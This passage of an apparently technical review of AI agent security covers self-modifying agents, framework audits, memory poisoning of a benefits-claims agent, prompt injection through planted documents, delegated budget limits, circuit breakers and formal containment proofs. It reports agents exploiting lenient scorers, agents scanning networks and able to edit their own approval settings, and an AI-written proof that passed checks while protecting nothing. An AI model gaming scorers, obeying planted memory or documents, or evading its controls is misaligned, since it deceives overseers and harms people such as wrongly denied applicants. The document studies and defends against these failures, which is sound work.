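Self-modification can still be useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also helped a model it had not evolved with, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. The best agent from a second benchmark, Polyglot, transferred less well, improving two Claude models by little more than one percentage point each. Other designs let an agent change more while it works. Live-SWE-Agent, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools in the middle of a task.

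Supporters of self-modification can reasonably argue for confining it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can edit its prompts, tools, skills and procedures, which together are called the genome. The agent can't write to a separate part, the kernel, which holds the scorers, hidden test data, budget and version history. The kernel also records tool calls itself instead of relying on the agent's report, a safeguard the marker experiment lacked.

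Each proposed change may affect at most 12 files in the genome. The kernel tests it on two sets of tasks and accepts it only if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the current version's. A change that raises the score by more than 0.3 waits for a person to review it, because such a jump is suspicious. The operator can restore any earlier version.

So far the gate has graded only one change that the system wrote for itself, a set of four pieces of advice drawn from earlier runs. The change raised one score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the gate rejected it. The system's new results in quantum information therefore all came from the original genome, and Ganesan says there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself on these problems.

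The agents couldn't edit the kernel's scorers, but the scorers also had faults. Agents exploited lenient scoring four times. In one case, an agent asked to build the smallest neural network that could add lowered the parameter count by moving some parameters into ordinary program constants. In two of the four cases, the agents disclosed the trick in their notes or reports. In another run, an agent wrote a scorer that ranked solutions in the wrong order, and none of the automatic checks detected the error.

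A gate like this might catch the certificate attack, because an agent's score could jump when it adopted the insecure practice, and that jump would send the change to a person for review. A weaker version of the attack, spread thinly through a large benchmark, might raise the score too little to trigger a review. The gate would then accept the change as a modest improvement that uses few resources.

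Restoring an earlier version of an agent repairs it only if someone knows which version was the last clean one. With a skill library, someone must also find every copy the agent made under a new name. Restoring the agent does not fix insecure code it has already written into other people's projects.

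## Framework audits and the dispute over who is responsible

Most of the faults described so far came to light one product at a time. An audit compares several frameworks against the same requirements, which should help show whether the faults lie in the frameworks or in what developers build with them. Auditors so far disagree. In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) blame the frameworks for leaving safeguards out or making them optional. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, mostly blames how developers design and configure their applications.

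### Six principles and three frameworks

In June 2026, Hossain and colleagues published their audit of LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and AutoGPT, an open-source agent designed to work with little supervision. They read each framework's documentation and source code, along with published security studies, and looked for six kinds of protection. A protection earned full marks only if it worked without configuration. They scored it as optional if a developer had to set it up, and as absent if the framework lacked it.

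| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning and execution | A policy check between the model's plan and the action | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Capability scoping | Fixed limits on each session's tools, arguments, call rate and duration | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Memory integrity | A check on every entry before it reaches long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
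| Validation between layers | A security check wherever data moves from one stage to the next | Optional | Absent | Optional |
| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Optional |
| Runtime monitoring | A detector that watches the run and contains anything abnormal | Optional | Optional | Optional |

None of the six worked by default in any of the three frameworks. Two raters scored all 18 combinations, and a third helped settle their disagreements. Cohen's kappa was 0.81, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which means the two raters differed on roughly two scores. They applied the rule consistently, but as Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, it records only whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works.

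Some of the scores are harsh. The OpenAI SDK fails on memory because it has no memory layer of its own, so a built-in check would have nothing to protect. LangChain's capability scoping counts as optional because the developer has to list the agent's tools, but an agent with no tools can't do much harm. The complaint applies once the developer adds a tool. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) notes that a LangChain agent that makes web requests is "bound only by whatever the developer chose to expose".

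Hossain and colleagues also infer that more autonomous frameworks have fewer safeguards. Three frameworks are too few to show a trend.

### One false note in a benefits agent

To test whether the missing memory check matters, the team built a LangChain agent that approved or denied claims for welfare benefits. It was supposed to approve anyone with an income below $40,000 and a household of more than two people. In each run the agent processed 40 synthetic claims from five regions, and at the eleventh claim the researchers inserted a false policy note into its memory. The note was an instruction to deny applicants from Region B with incomes under $30,000.

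The main model was Qwen-2.5 3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. After the note, it wrongly denied every eligible applicant from Region B, and the region's wrongful denial rate reached 88.9%. The team repeated the test with two commercial models, then tried two more on a stricter rule with five conditions, which also covered dependent children, earlier benefits and length of residence.

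| Model | Rule | Accuracy without attack | After the false note | With the memory validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 3B, mean of three runs | Simple | 90.8% | 55.8% | 96.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Simple | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | Simple | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Five conditions | 100% | 92.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five conditions | 92.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

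The note worked on all five models, so the result doesn't depend on the smallest one being weak. But the numbers of applicants are very small. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o, the drop is five wrong decisions in 40, so the 100% "corruption rate" reported for them covers at most five people. Qwen averaged 14 more mistakes than before the attack, many of them on claims that the note didn't target. With the validator on, Qwen scored higher than it had with no attack. A validator can't cause that, so this model's results must vary a good deal by chance.

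The five-condition test shows how such an attack could go unnoticed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made only six mistakes in 80 claims, but its wrongful denial rate in Region B rose from zero to 75%. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 25% to 87.5%, the 3.5-fold increase in the paper's headline figure. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy could easily miss this, but comparing denials by region would probably reveal it within weeks, so the harm is less well hidden than Hossain and colleagues suggest.

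They also project about 8,900 wrongful denials a month in a system that handles 50,000 applications. They assume that a fifth of all applicants match the target and that nobody notices.

The validator is a short program that inspects each entry before it reaches memory. It rejected the false note every time and took about 0.016 milliseconds per call. The team also tried 100 prompts designed to make the agent read files outside its folder, call unauthorised web services or change protected files. All 100 succeeded until the team added a gate with a list of permitted tools and a check on each file's true location. The gate blocked all of them and took 0.13 milliseconds per call. This is the most useful result in the paper because it shows that slowness is not a good reason to leave such checks out.

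### What the validator would miss

Hossain and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the defences, and didn't test the defences against an attacker who knew them and adapted. The validator searches for fixed patterns, such as wording that denies benefits to a particular group, and the false note contained exactly that wording. They concede that rewording could defeat the validator.

The validator also checks some entries too loosely. An entry labelled as external must be in a set data format and must not contain wording that overrides policy. An entry of unknown origin skips both tests, although the paper itself recommends rejecting untrusted input by default. If an agent read a stranger's document and saved its own summary, the summary would presumably carry the agent's label and skip both tests too.

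A theorem in the paper states that if a system has a policy gate and validates memory entries, no single poisoned entry can cause a lasting policy violation. The proof assumes that the validator rejects every harmful entry. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, because such an entry never reaches memory. The theorem doesn't show how to build such a validator, which is the hard part because a true policy note and a false one may differ only in who issued them.

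The tool gate would not have caught the wrongful denials either, because the agent is allowed to deny claims. In this experiment, though, ordinary code could have applied the eligibility rule, so a gate that recalculated each decision would have stopped every wrongful denial, whatever the memory contained.

### The same application in CrewAI and AutoGen

In May 2025, Unit 42 built the same investment assistant with both CrewAI and AutoGen, using identical instructions, models and tools. In each version, one agent dealt with the customer, another gathered news and a third managed the portfolio. Unit 42 ran nine attacks on both versions, including ones that revealed the agents' instructions, stole credentials and exposed other customers' transactions. It attributed most of the weaknesses to "insecure design patterns, misconfigurations and unsafe tool integrations" rather than to the frameworks.

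In one of the attacks, a tool returned any transaction whose number the customer supplied, without checking that it belonged to them. A framework can't determine which customer owns which record, so the developer has to write that check.

However, the comparison is a weak test of who is to blame. Both versions contained the same flawed tools, so both were bound to fail in much the same way. Hossain and colleagues would have predicted the same outcome, since neither framework had a built-in check that stopped the attacks. The frameworks also share some of the blame. CrewAI itself supplied the tool that let the news agent open pages on a private internal network, and Unit 42 writes that most frameworks run code in containers whose default settings are often insufficient. Its advice to combine several layers of protection is sound, though Palo Alto Networks sells some of those layers.

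A better test keeps the model and the tasks fixed and changes the agent design. *Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight designs, 14 kinds of attack and 91 research tasks. On average, attacks broke a security rule in anywhere from 29% of runs for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT, with CrewAI at 48%. If developers' choices explained all of these failures, the gap should have been much smaller.

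Puppala and colleagues then loosened one setting at a time. The success rate rose from 58% to 81% for attacks that run up costs, and from 22% to 49% for abuse of code execution. For poisoned documents and manipulated plans, it changed by less than ten percentage points. Careful configuration would therefore help a lot against the first two kinds of attack but very little against the other two.

The exact figures deserve caution because some of them conflict. One table shows direct prompt injection succeeding in at least 30% of runs for all eight designs, while the text gives its average success rate as below 20%. Puppala and colleagues also say that they are comparing design patterns and don't claim to rank particular products.

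### Eighteen advisories from one researcher

Christopher Lusk's *What I Learned Auditing 9 AI Agent Frameworks* is dated April 2025, which can't be right; the intended date is almost certainly April 2026. Lusk reports flaws in OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 and took its present name in January 2026. The post also includes a scan of 1,139 MCP servers that Lusk described in a companion post, *The MCP Threat Model Has a Blind Spot. 1,139 Servers Prove It* (March 2026).

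Lusk, who was fairly new to security research, took each security check in a framework's code and looked for the same check at every other entry point that handled the same data. Most of the flaws were missing checks, not faulty ones. Typically, a visual editor let users build only permitted workflows, but the engine also ran workflows the editor would have refused. Anyone who sent a request directly to the engine could bypass the editor's limits, and so could a model manipulated by prompt injection. This is the same mistake as relying on checks in the browser, which web developers learned not to do about twenty years ago.

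Lusk sent maintainers 18 advisories. They accepted and patched six and closed two as disputed or intended behaviour. Seven were still going through disclosure, and Lusk's post doesn't give the status of the other three. Lusk also withholds most technical details, so readers can't judge how serious the flaws were. The most common kind of flaw let an agent's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach.

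The audits found no weaknesses in two frameworks, CrewAI and IronClaw, which reimplements OpenClaw's design in the programming language Rust. Lusk gives Rust much of the credit. That seems to be too much, because Rust prevents certain kinds of programming error but doesn't add a permission check that a developer forgot to write.

CrewAI had vulnerabilities despite its clean result. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists four in its notice *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read*, and attributes three of them to improper default configuration. An attacker who could talk to an agent with the code interpreter turned on might combine the vulnerabilities through prompt injection. CrewAI could also fall back to a less secure way of running code when Docker was unavailable, and Cullen, who wrote the notice, advises users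 to prevent this.

CERT/CC had notified CrewAI of vulnerabilities in January 2026, before Lusk's audit, so Lusk's result shows only that one person using one method found nothing. The notification also seems to conflict with Unit 42's emphasis that CrewAI was not vulnerable, although Unit 42 was writing a year earlier about different attacks.

### How little research covers tools and sandboxes

Academic papers could help settle the dispute over responsibility, but few study the relevant parts of an agent. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, an August 2026 review by Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, screened 743 records and kept 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% of the 85 dealt mainly with the model's input, including prompt injection and jailbreaking. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with tool misuse, code injection or sandbox escapes.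 Papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by 3.9 to one.

The imbalance is probably real, but the review exaggerates it. The reviewers gave each paper one primary vulnerability type, so a paper about a prompt injection that ends in tool misuse could count only as prompt injection. One reviewer classified most of the papers. A second independently checked 15, and their classifications agreed closely.

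The review also stops at December 2025, just before a wave of work on real frameworks. In April 2026, for example, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories about OpenClaw alone. All three reviewers also worked on *The Containment Gap*, so the review is not independent support for that paper's argument.

### Secure defaults or documented flexibility

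Hossain and colleagues want frameworks to refuse any tool that the developer hasn't listed, pass every action through a policy gate and reject memory entries from untrusted sources. Developers could relax these rules, but only deliberately. The main argument for these defaults is that many developers never turn on optional protection.

Lusk's scan of MCP servers gives some support. The MCP standard leaves authentication to server developers, and the scanner flagged 53% of the servers as having none. These automated matches are unconfirmed, but even half that figure would suggest that optional security works poorly. Developers may not know which parts need extra care, either. Microsoft (2025) found flaws in two optional LangChain packages and noted that customers might use them without knowing how they differed from the core product.

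LangChain puts more of the responsibility on developers. Its *Security policy* tells them to limit permissions, consider running agents in containers and assume that a model may use its access in any way its permissions allow. Its disclosure policy for outside researchers says that running a developer's code or configuration as designed is "expected behavior". Under that policy, prompt injection counts as a vulnerability only when it exploits a flaw in the framework's code.

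By that standard, Semantic Kernel's exposed download function was a vulnerability, while the false benefits note was not, because LangChain stored and returned the text as intended. The position is defensible because a general-purpose framework's developers can't know which files are secret or who may change a benefits policy. Strict defaults can also backfire when they block ordinary work, as with the users who turned off their agents' sandboxes.

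But LangChain's policy also gives the framework a duty to provide secure defaults. The policy excludes flaws that appear only when a developer relaxes a secure default, which is fair only if the defaults are secure.

A framework that lets developers choose between components also has to document how the choice affects security. Lusk planted a document in a collection that a LlamaIndex agent searched. The document contained instructions about which tool to choose. The agent chose the wrong tool in 50% to 83% of tests when it used a component that returned the document's raw text. The planted document had no measurable effect when the agent used a component that summarised the text first. LlamaIndex excludes prompt injection from its security policy, which Lusk considers reasonable. But according to Lusk, the security difference between the two components isn't documented anywhere, and developers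 can hardly be responsible for a choice they don't know they are making.

### LangGraph's "by design" reply

LangGraph's maintainers closed one of Lusk's advisories, replying that the behaviour was "by design". Lusk disagreed at first but later accepted this as a legitimate answer when the behaviour is documented. Lusk doesn't describe the finding, so readers can't judge whether the maintainers were right. Another LangGraph flaw has a fuller public record and can be used to test the same reasoning.

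LangGraph saves records of a run's state, called checkpoints, and loads them later. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), an entry in a security advisory database, explains that a tampered checkpoint could run code when LangGraph loaded it. The advisory calls this a "defense-in-depth" issue because an attacker would first need to alter the stored checkpoints, which would usually mean that a serious failure had already occurred. On this view, the developer is responsible for keeping the store safe.

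*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) showed how that assumption could fail. A separate flaw in LangGraph's search through past checkpoints let anyone who controlled the search filter insert a false checkpoint into the results without write access to the store. Together, the two flaws let an outsider run code on the server. The attack required a self-hosted application that used a particular type of database and let users supply the filter.

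LangChain broke the chain in December 2025 by fixing the search flaw, three weeks after Porat's team at Check Point reported it. It then fixed checkpoint loading in March 2026. According to the March advisory, the maintainers knew of no practical attack on existing deployments. That was fair for applications with the December fix, but not for older ones that still let users supply the filter.

The March change also left users to turn on a strict mode by hand, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23498* recommends. In June, LangGraph repaired a similar fault in the way it loaded another data format, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) again describes as defence in depth. This time the maintainers restricted the default behaviour, so users got the protection by upgrading, with almost no disruption. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-59230* explains that LangGraph no longer relied on the removed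 feature when it saved checkpoints, so the change didn't affect new ones.

"By design" is a fair reply when the maintainers have documented the behaviour and developers can meet the condition it depends on. In the checkpoint case, developers could lock down the store and still be exposed, because the framework's own search function let false checkpoints in. The framework should have closed that gap by default, especially since the June repair shows that a safer default can have little downside.

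Rules about who qualifies for benefits or who owns a transaction have to come from the developer. Securing memory takes work from both the framework and the developer. The framework can record where each entry came from, including entries the agent wrote after reading somebody else's text, and the developer can then decide which sources may change a policy.

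## What resource limits and behavioural constraints would require

Deciding whether the framework or the developer should supply a safeguard leaves open what the safeguard has to do. Many of the agents described so far had limits that covered too little or rules they could get around.

### Why a limit per agent fails under delegation

Suppose a framework lets each agent take 25 turns, which is within the range of common defaults, and start three others. The first agent starts three, those start nine, and so on, down to four levels below the first:

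1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 agents

At 25 turns each, the agents may make 3,025 model calls without exceeding a limit. If every agent starts with 2,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per turn, as in the earlier cost example, they read about 42 million input tokens. That costs about $127 at $3 per million. An owner who saw only the 25-turn limit would have expected to pay about $1. Cutting the limit to ten turns still allows 1,210 calls, and adding a fifth level at 25 turns allows 9,100.

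A spending limit per agent has the same fault. Docker, the container software company, notes in its documentation that if each agent had a separate allowance, a run could multiply its spending by starting more agents. Its agent software avoids this by making all agents that use a named budget share one total.

Writing a budget into each agent's credentials doesn't limit total spending either. *AIP* (2026) describes signed passes that one agent gives another when it delegates a task. A pass can limit the second agent's spending to 50 cents, but the limit applies only to that pass and doesn't track what has already been spent. An agent with 50 cents could give three helpers valid 50-cent passes, and together they could spend $1.50. *AIP* leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

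Tools that check spending as requests pass to the model provider often miss a run's total too. Microsoft notes that most of them check one request at a time, while a run may include retries, helper agents and a hand-off to another service. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes caps on calls and dollars for a whole session, which work only if every call includes the session's identifier. Developers should set the software to reject calls without one, because otherwise a helper agent that omits it can spend outside the cap.

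Turn limits are a poor substitute for spending limits, even with a single agent. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 reports of agents running over budget in 21 projects. The worst incident cost one user about $2,150. Because Khan searched for such failures, the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are.

Khan also gave a retrying agent a two-cent spending cap and ran it 30 times under each of five existing controls. Three were turn or step limits, in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and two were tools that track spending. The agent exceeded the cap every time. The turn limits did not track cost, and the spending tools checked it only after each call returned, so they allowed one call too many. An extra call matters much more with a two-cent cap than with a $100 cap, where it hardly matters unless many agents make one at the same moment.

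### A budget shared by the whole tree

The remedy is one account for the whole tree of agents, kept where no agent can write to it. Let *B* be the budget, *S* the amount spent so far and *R* the amount reserved for calls that haven't finished. Every model call, by any agent at any level, then follows these steps:

1. Work out *m*, the most the call could cost, from the length of its input and the maximum length of its output.
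2. Check whether *S* + *R* + *m* is at most *B*. If so, add *m* to *R*. If not, refuse the call. No other agent may use the account between the check and the addition.
3. Make the call.
4. When the provider reports the actual cost *a*, subtract *m* from *R* and add *a* to *S*. This charges what the call used and refunds the rest.

*S* + *R* starts at zero. Step 2 never lets it exceed *B*, and step 4 can't raise it as long as *a* is no more than *m*. The tree therefore can't spend more than *B*, however many agents it contains. The same steps can limit calls instead of dollars. With a budget of 500 calls, the 121 agents make 500 calls in total instead of 3,025.

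Suppose the budget is $10, the agents have spent $9.40, and a call in progress has reserved $0.40. A new call that could cost $0.30 would bring the total to $10.10, so the account rejects it. If the earlier call turns out to cost $0.10, the total falls to $9.50 and the new call can go ahead.

Step 2 has to be indivisible because agents work at the same time. In another test, Khan gave three agents a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and calls that cost 23 units each. When each agent checked the budget before its call and recorded the cost afterwards, all three saw the full budget and made their calls, spending 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. With a lock around the check and a reservation of 31 units per call, the agents never overspent. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how agents can overspend but don't measure how often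 this happens in practice.

The locked version let only one of the three agents run, which was more cautious than necessary. That agent's call settled at 23 units, leaving 37, enough for a second reservation. A framework could make agents wait while other calls are in progress and refuse them only when no refund could free enough money.

Giving each agent a fixed share also prevents the overspending, but it can leave money unused. When Khan split the 60 units into three shares of 20, no agent could reserve 31, so none ran. With 100 units, all three ran and spent 69. A shared budget is more flexible, but one runaway agent can use it all. Docker lets several budgets apply to an agent at once, so a developer can give one group of agents a tighter cap than the whole run. But the whole run stops as soon as one budget runs out, so one group's overspending also stops the other agents.

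*L3M* (2026) describes a framework for agents that extend and improve themselves, in which a child agent's budget is a loan from its parent. A parent can't lend more than it has left, and the loan returns to the parent when the child ends. This avoids both problems, although the framework's guarantee on spending covers one batch of loans at a time and not the whole tree of agents.

All of these schemes need a high enough value of *m*. Khan's default estimate reserved 2.5 times the actual cost at the median and 6.2 times on average. Having the provider count the tokens brought the ratio close to 1 but added about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call. Neither method is safe for models that reason before answering, as most leading models now do, because some providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. For these models, the owner also needs the provider's own cap on reasoning.

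### Calls in flight, retries and background jobs

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, show why an account must not refund the reservation for a call when the reply times out. Suppose a manager authorises two payments and two agents get one each. The second agent makes its payment. The first sends its own, but the reply gets lost, and after a timeout the software refunds the reservation. The second agent spends the refund, and then the first agent's payment goes through, making three payments under an authorisation for two. A longer timeout wouldn't help, because the sender can't tell a payment that never happened from one whose confirmation is late.

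The design keeps the amount reserved until the payment service sends a signed receipt or proves that the payment never happened and no longer can. If neither arrives, an administrator can permanently write the amount off. Lost replies can therefore lock up part of the budget indefinitely. That is reasonable for payments, but for cheap model calls it is simpler to charge the full reservation.

Cancelling a run should work similarly. New actions should stop at once, as they do with SoundGate, but calls already sent should keep their reservations until their outcomes are known.

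A retried model call needs a new reservation, because the provider may charge for it again. A retried payment should carry the original identifier, as SoundGate requires. This is easy when ordinary code handles the retry. But in the three set-ups that *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares, including ones built with the OpenAI Agents SDK and LangChain, the model decides whether to retry a failed tool call, and its second request can look like a new one. The framework should therefore build the identifier from something stable, such as the invoice number, rather than from the model's request.

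Zhu and Wang also show that two groups of agents that have lost contact can't safely spend from the same remaining budget, so each needs a share set aside beforehand. They proved that their spending limit holds in an abstract model and tested it with two processes and deliberate crashes, but offer no evidence from production use. The proof assumes that agents can reach the payment service only through a gateway that checks the reservation.

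Background jobs have to use the budget of the task that started them, so that a scheduled job doesn't get a new budget each time it runs. Scripts like the ones Ash left running also need limits on processor time and disk space. To prevent leftover agents, *L3M* defines three levels of permission for a parent agent: it may start no children, only children that end when the call that started them returns, or longer-lived children. Most agents need only the second level.

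### Separate limits for money, time, depth and outside effects

Money alone is a bad measure of harm because an agent could send thousands of emails on a $1 budget. Zhu and Wang keep a separate balance for each resource and forbid exchanges between balances unless somebody has authorised a rate. Different limits also need to pass from parent to child agents in different ways.

| Limit | What it counts | What a new agent gets |
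|---|---|---|
| Money | The most a call could cost, then its actual cost | Access to the shared account |
| Time | Time left until a fixed deadline for the whole job | The same deadline as its parent |
| Depth | Levels of delegation still allowed | One level fewer than its parent |
| Number of agents | All agents started during the job | Access to the shared count |
| Outside effects | Payments, emails and deletions, each counted separately | Access to the shared counts, if the task needs them |

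A common deadline for all the agents on a job limits how long the whole job can run. With only a one-hour limit on each agent, a chain of five could run for nearly five hours, because each agent could start the next just before its own hour ran out.

A depth limit needs to be combined with a limit on the total number of agents. A system that allows four levels of agents below the first can reach 121 agents if each one starts three others, and 11,111 if each starts ten.

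### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker can stop a run before its budget is spent, once failures, spending or repetition pass a threshold. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes the standard design, which has three states. Their names come from electrical circuits, so a closed breaker lets calls through.

While the breaker is closed, it counts failures. If too many occur within a set period, it opens, and every call fails immediately without reaching the service. After a waiting period, it becomes half-open and lets a few calls through as a test. If they succeed, it closes again. If any fails, it reopens and the wait starts over.

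*HiveMind* (2026) describes a scheduler for many agents running at once, with typical circuit breaker settings. The breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, waits ten seconds and then tests the service with a single request. If the service never recovers, this permits up to 8,640 tests a day. Failed requests to a model provider usually cost nothing. But if the breaker covered a whole task and each test was a new attempt that read 100,000 tokens, the tests would cost about $2,600 a day at $3 per million tokens. A breaker that keeps testing automatically slows a loop but doesn't limit the total number of attempts, so it also needs a budget.

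The usual trigger, a high error rate, also misses many agent loops. When the bug-fixing agent keeps editing code because the test server is down, its model calls all succeed. A breaker for agents has to detect a lack of progress, such as the same call returning the same result or the same test failing after several edits. Other useful signs are unusually fast spending, a sudden rise in the number of agents, and repeated requests that the policy has refused. Those requests may come from an injected instruction or from an agent searching for a way around a rule. At OpenAI, a breaker could have halted the evaluation as soon as monitoring detected agents scanning the network.

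*ClawSentry* (2026), for example, describes a security monitor for agents that uses such thresholds. By default, the monitor raises its risk score after 10 calls to one tool within five seconds, 20 calls to one tool within a minute, or 60 calls of any kind within a minute.

An agent doing legitimate work could easily exceed these thresholds. A coding agent may open ten files in five seconds while searching a project, and 121 agents sharing one session would exceed 60 calls a minute if each made one call every two minutes. This does little harm if it only raises a risk score, but if the breaker opens, it may stop the agents halfway through a set of related changes. An attacker who can cause errors could also trip the breaker to disable the agents.

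Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent services, because a fault in one service then blocks calls to the others. It also warns that a breaker left open too long keeps rejecting calls after the fault has gone. Separate breakers for each tool, plus one for the whole run's spending, would reduce the damage from false trips.

Who may reset a breaker should depend on why it opened. A timer is fine for a brief outage, but Microsoft recommends a manual reset by an administrator where recovery times vary widely. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents whose behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the measured drift falls back below its threshold within a set time, the system may recover by itself. Otherwise, the decision goes to an authority outside the system. The system may not change its own baseline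 to clear the alarm.

Neither an agent nor its parent agent should be able to reset a circuit breaker, whether it was triggered by runaway spending or a suspected attack. If either could, the stop would depend on a model's decision. A reset also shouldn't refill the budget.

### What behavioural constraints would require

Budgets and breakers limit how much an agent does. To restrict which actions it can take, an owner first needs a policy that the agent can't write to, unlike Copilot's original approval setting, which the agent could change. The policy includes everything the checks depend on: permission rules, lists of tools, hooks, budgets, breaker thresholds and any file that these load. It also includes settings files that don't exist yet and the settings files of other agents on the same computer.

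In *L3M*, a person grants the permissions at the root of the tree, and no agent can write them. A child's permissions must fit within its parent's. If the parent requests more for the child, the framework refuses the request instead of trimming it. Refusing is better because it immediately signals to the parent that the child couldn't have done the job as planned.

A protected policy also needs complete mediation, which means checking the final arguments of every action that has an external effect, including actions by shell commands, background jobs and helper agents.

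An agent that holds the key to a payment service can skip the check by contacting the service directly. The component that does the checking should therefore hold the key, and the agent should get only narrow credentials for its current task. Zhu and Wang point out that when an agent loses contact with the system, taking back its budget isn't enough if it still has its own credentials for the service. Narrow credentials also reduce the damage if the policy contains a mistake.

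Agents also need to make some lasting changes to their instructions, memory and skills. Each change should create a new version and record which agent made it and what that agent had been reading, so the owner can restore an earlier version and trace anything derived from a bad one. YoloFS does part of this for files. Many effects on outside systems can't be reversed. Zhu and Wang observe that a refund for a duplicate purchase may fail or cost money, and that even if the refund succeeds, the agent has still exceeded its limit. For such actions, the main protection is the check made beforehand.

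To find the last good version, the owner needs a log that the agent can't alter, written by the component that performs each action. Keeping the log on a separate machine that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones would preserve it even if the agent took over the machine it runs on.

### What Containment Verification proved about PocketFlow

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a minimal framework of about 100 lines, enforces rules of this kind whatever the model does. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such proof for an agent framework.

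The proof assumes that the model may return any action from a fixed list of types, which for PocketFlow had four. Under the three rules, the agent may read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. The proof covers every possible sequence of actions, so it still holds if the model is more capable or more deceptive.

Moon and Varshney wrote the rules into an abstract description of the framework, then wrote a more detailed description of how the framework handles each action. They showed that the two start in matching states and that each step of the detailed version matches a permitted step of the abstract one. By induction, a run of any length obeys the rules. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to verify the argument and compile the result into Python.

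The guarantee assumes that every outside effect passes through the listed actions. If a library opens its own network connection, or Python or the operating system has a flaw, the proof doesn't apply. The guarantee also depends on the correctness of Dafny's compiler and of the code that turns the model's text into a typed action. Moon and Varshney recommend a sandbox as well, to limit the damage from faults in the software beneath the framework.

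In the published excerpt, the proof requires each file path to start with the name of the permitted folder. A path can start that way and still lead elsewhere, so this rule protects files only if other code first works out the path's true location, as the repaired Semantic Kernel does. The step limit, like the framework limits described earlier, applies only to a single run.

AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and in one experiment a valid proof protected nothing. The second test program read documents from an approved list, but the standard template for the rules had fields only for files and tools. When the model could see the program's code, it left the tool field empty, so the rule that every tool call must be on the approved list was true only because there were no tool calls to check. The result still passed all three of the project's quality checks. When the model couldn't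 see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, so the rule checked the documents against the approved list.

Even a correct proof about typed actions can't distinguish good uses of an action from bad ones. If the policy lets an agent read project files and send email, the agent can email a password from those files to a stranger without violating the policy. The benefits agent that wrongly denied claims also used only a permitted action.

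Developers can narrow the actions, for example by permitting email only to known customers or payments only for invoices that match an order. But such rules cannot establish that an email is truthful, and Moon and Varshney exclude such questions from their method. They also acknowledge that the broadest permitted action limits what the method can guarantee. If that action is a general shell command, as it is for most coding agents, the proof guarantees very little.

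### Guidance from OWASP, NIST and the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of June 2026 supports several of these requirements. It recommends fixed controls outside the model's reasoning, including limits on tools and actions that no text in the context can override, and advises giving agents only the access they need. It also relays a proposal from Meta that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Under that rule, an agent that reads strangers' messages and has access to a private inbox couldn't send anything, which would prevent the password leak.

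The brief covers other safeguards in less detail. It suggests audit logs where appropriate and mentions reversibility only as part of a possible future. It doesn't discuss how to stop an agent from editing its own settings or how to limit spending across a tree of agents. A developer could follow all of its advice and still build the system of 121 agents, though gaps are to be expected in what is described as a preliminary overview.

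OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 sets of security guidance against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3% coverage. Its actual coverage is probably lower, because the scoring scale has three points and the reported averages suggest that it starts at 1. If so, guidance that ignored every threat would still get 33%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no guidance covered a majority of the threats in any category, which is hard to reconcile with 65.3% unless that figure includes partial credit.

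The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used security standards. The Frontier Model Forum considers these standards still relevant to the infrastructure around an agent, but notes that NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014, was not designed for what agents can now do. NIST has since asked for comments on agent security, and Nguyen and colleagues wrote their study in response. They object that most existing guidance assumes programs that follow a fixed path and keep no memory between tasks.

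The complaint is fair, but it matters less for the requirements above than it might seem. A rule about who may write to a settings file works the same way whether or not the program trying to write to it is predictable. Older guidance has more trouble with delegation and memory, where both permission to act and untrusted text pass from one agent to the next.

### Approval fatigue and lost usefulness

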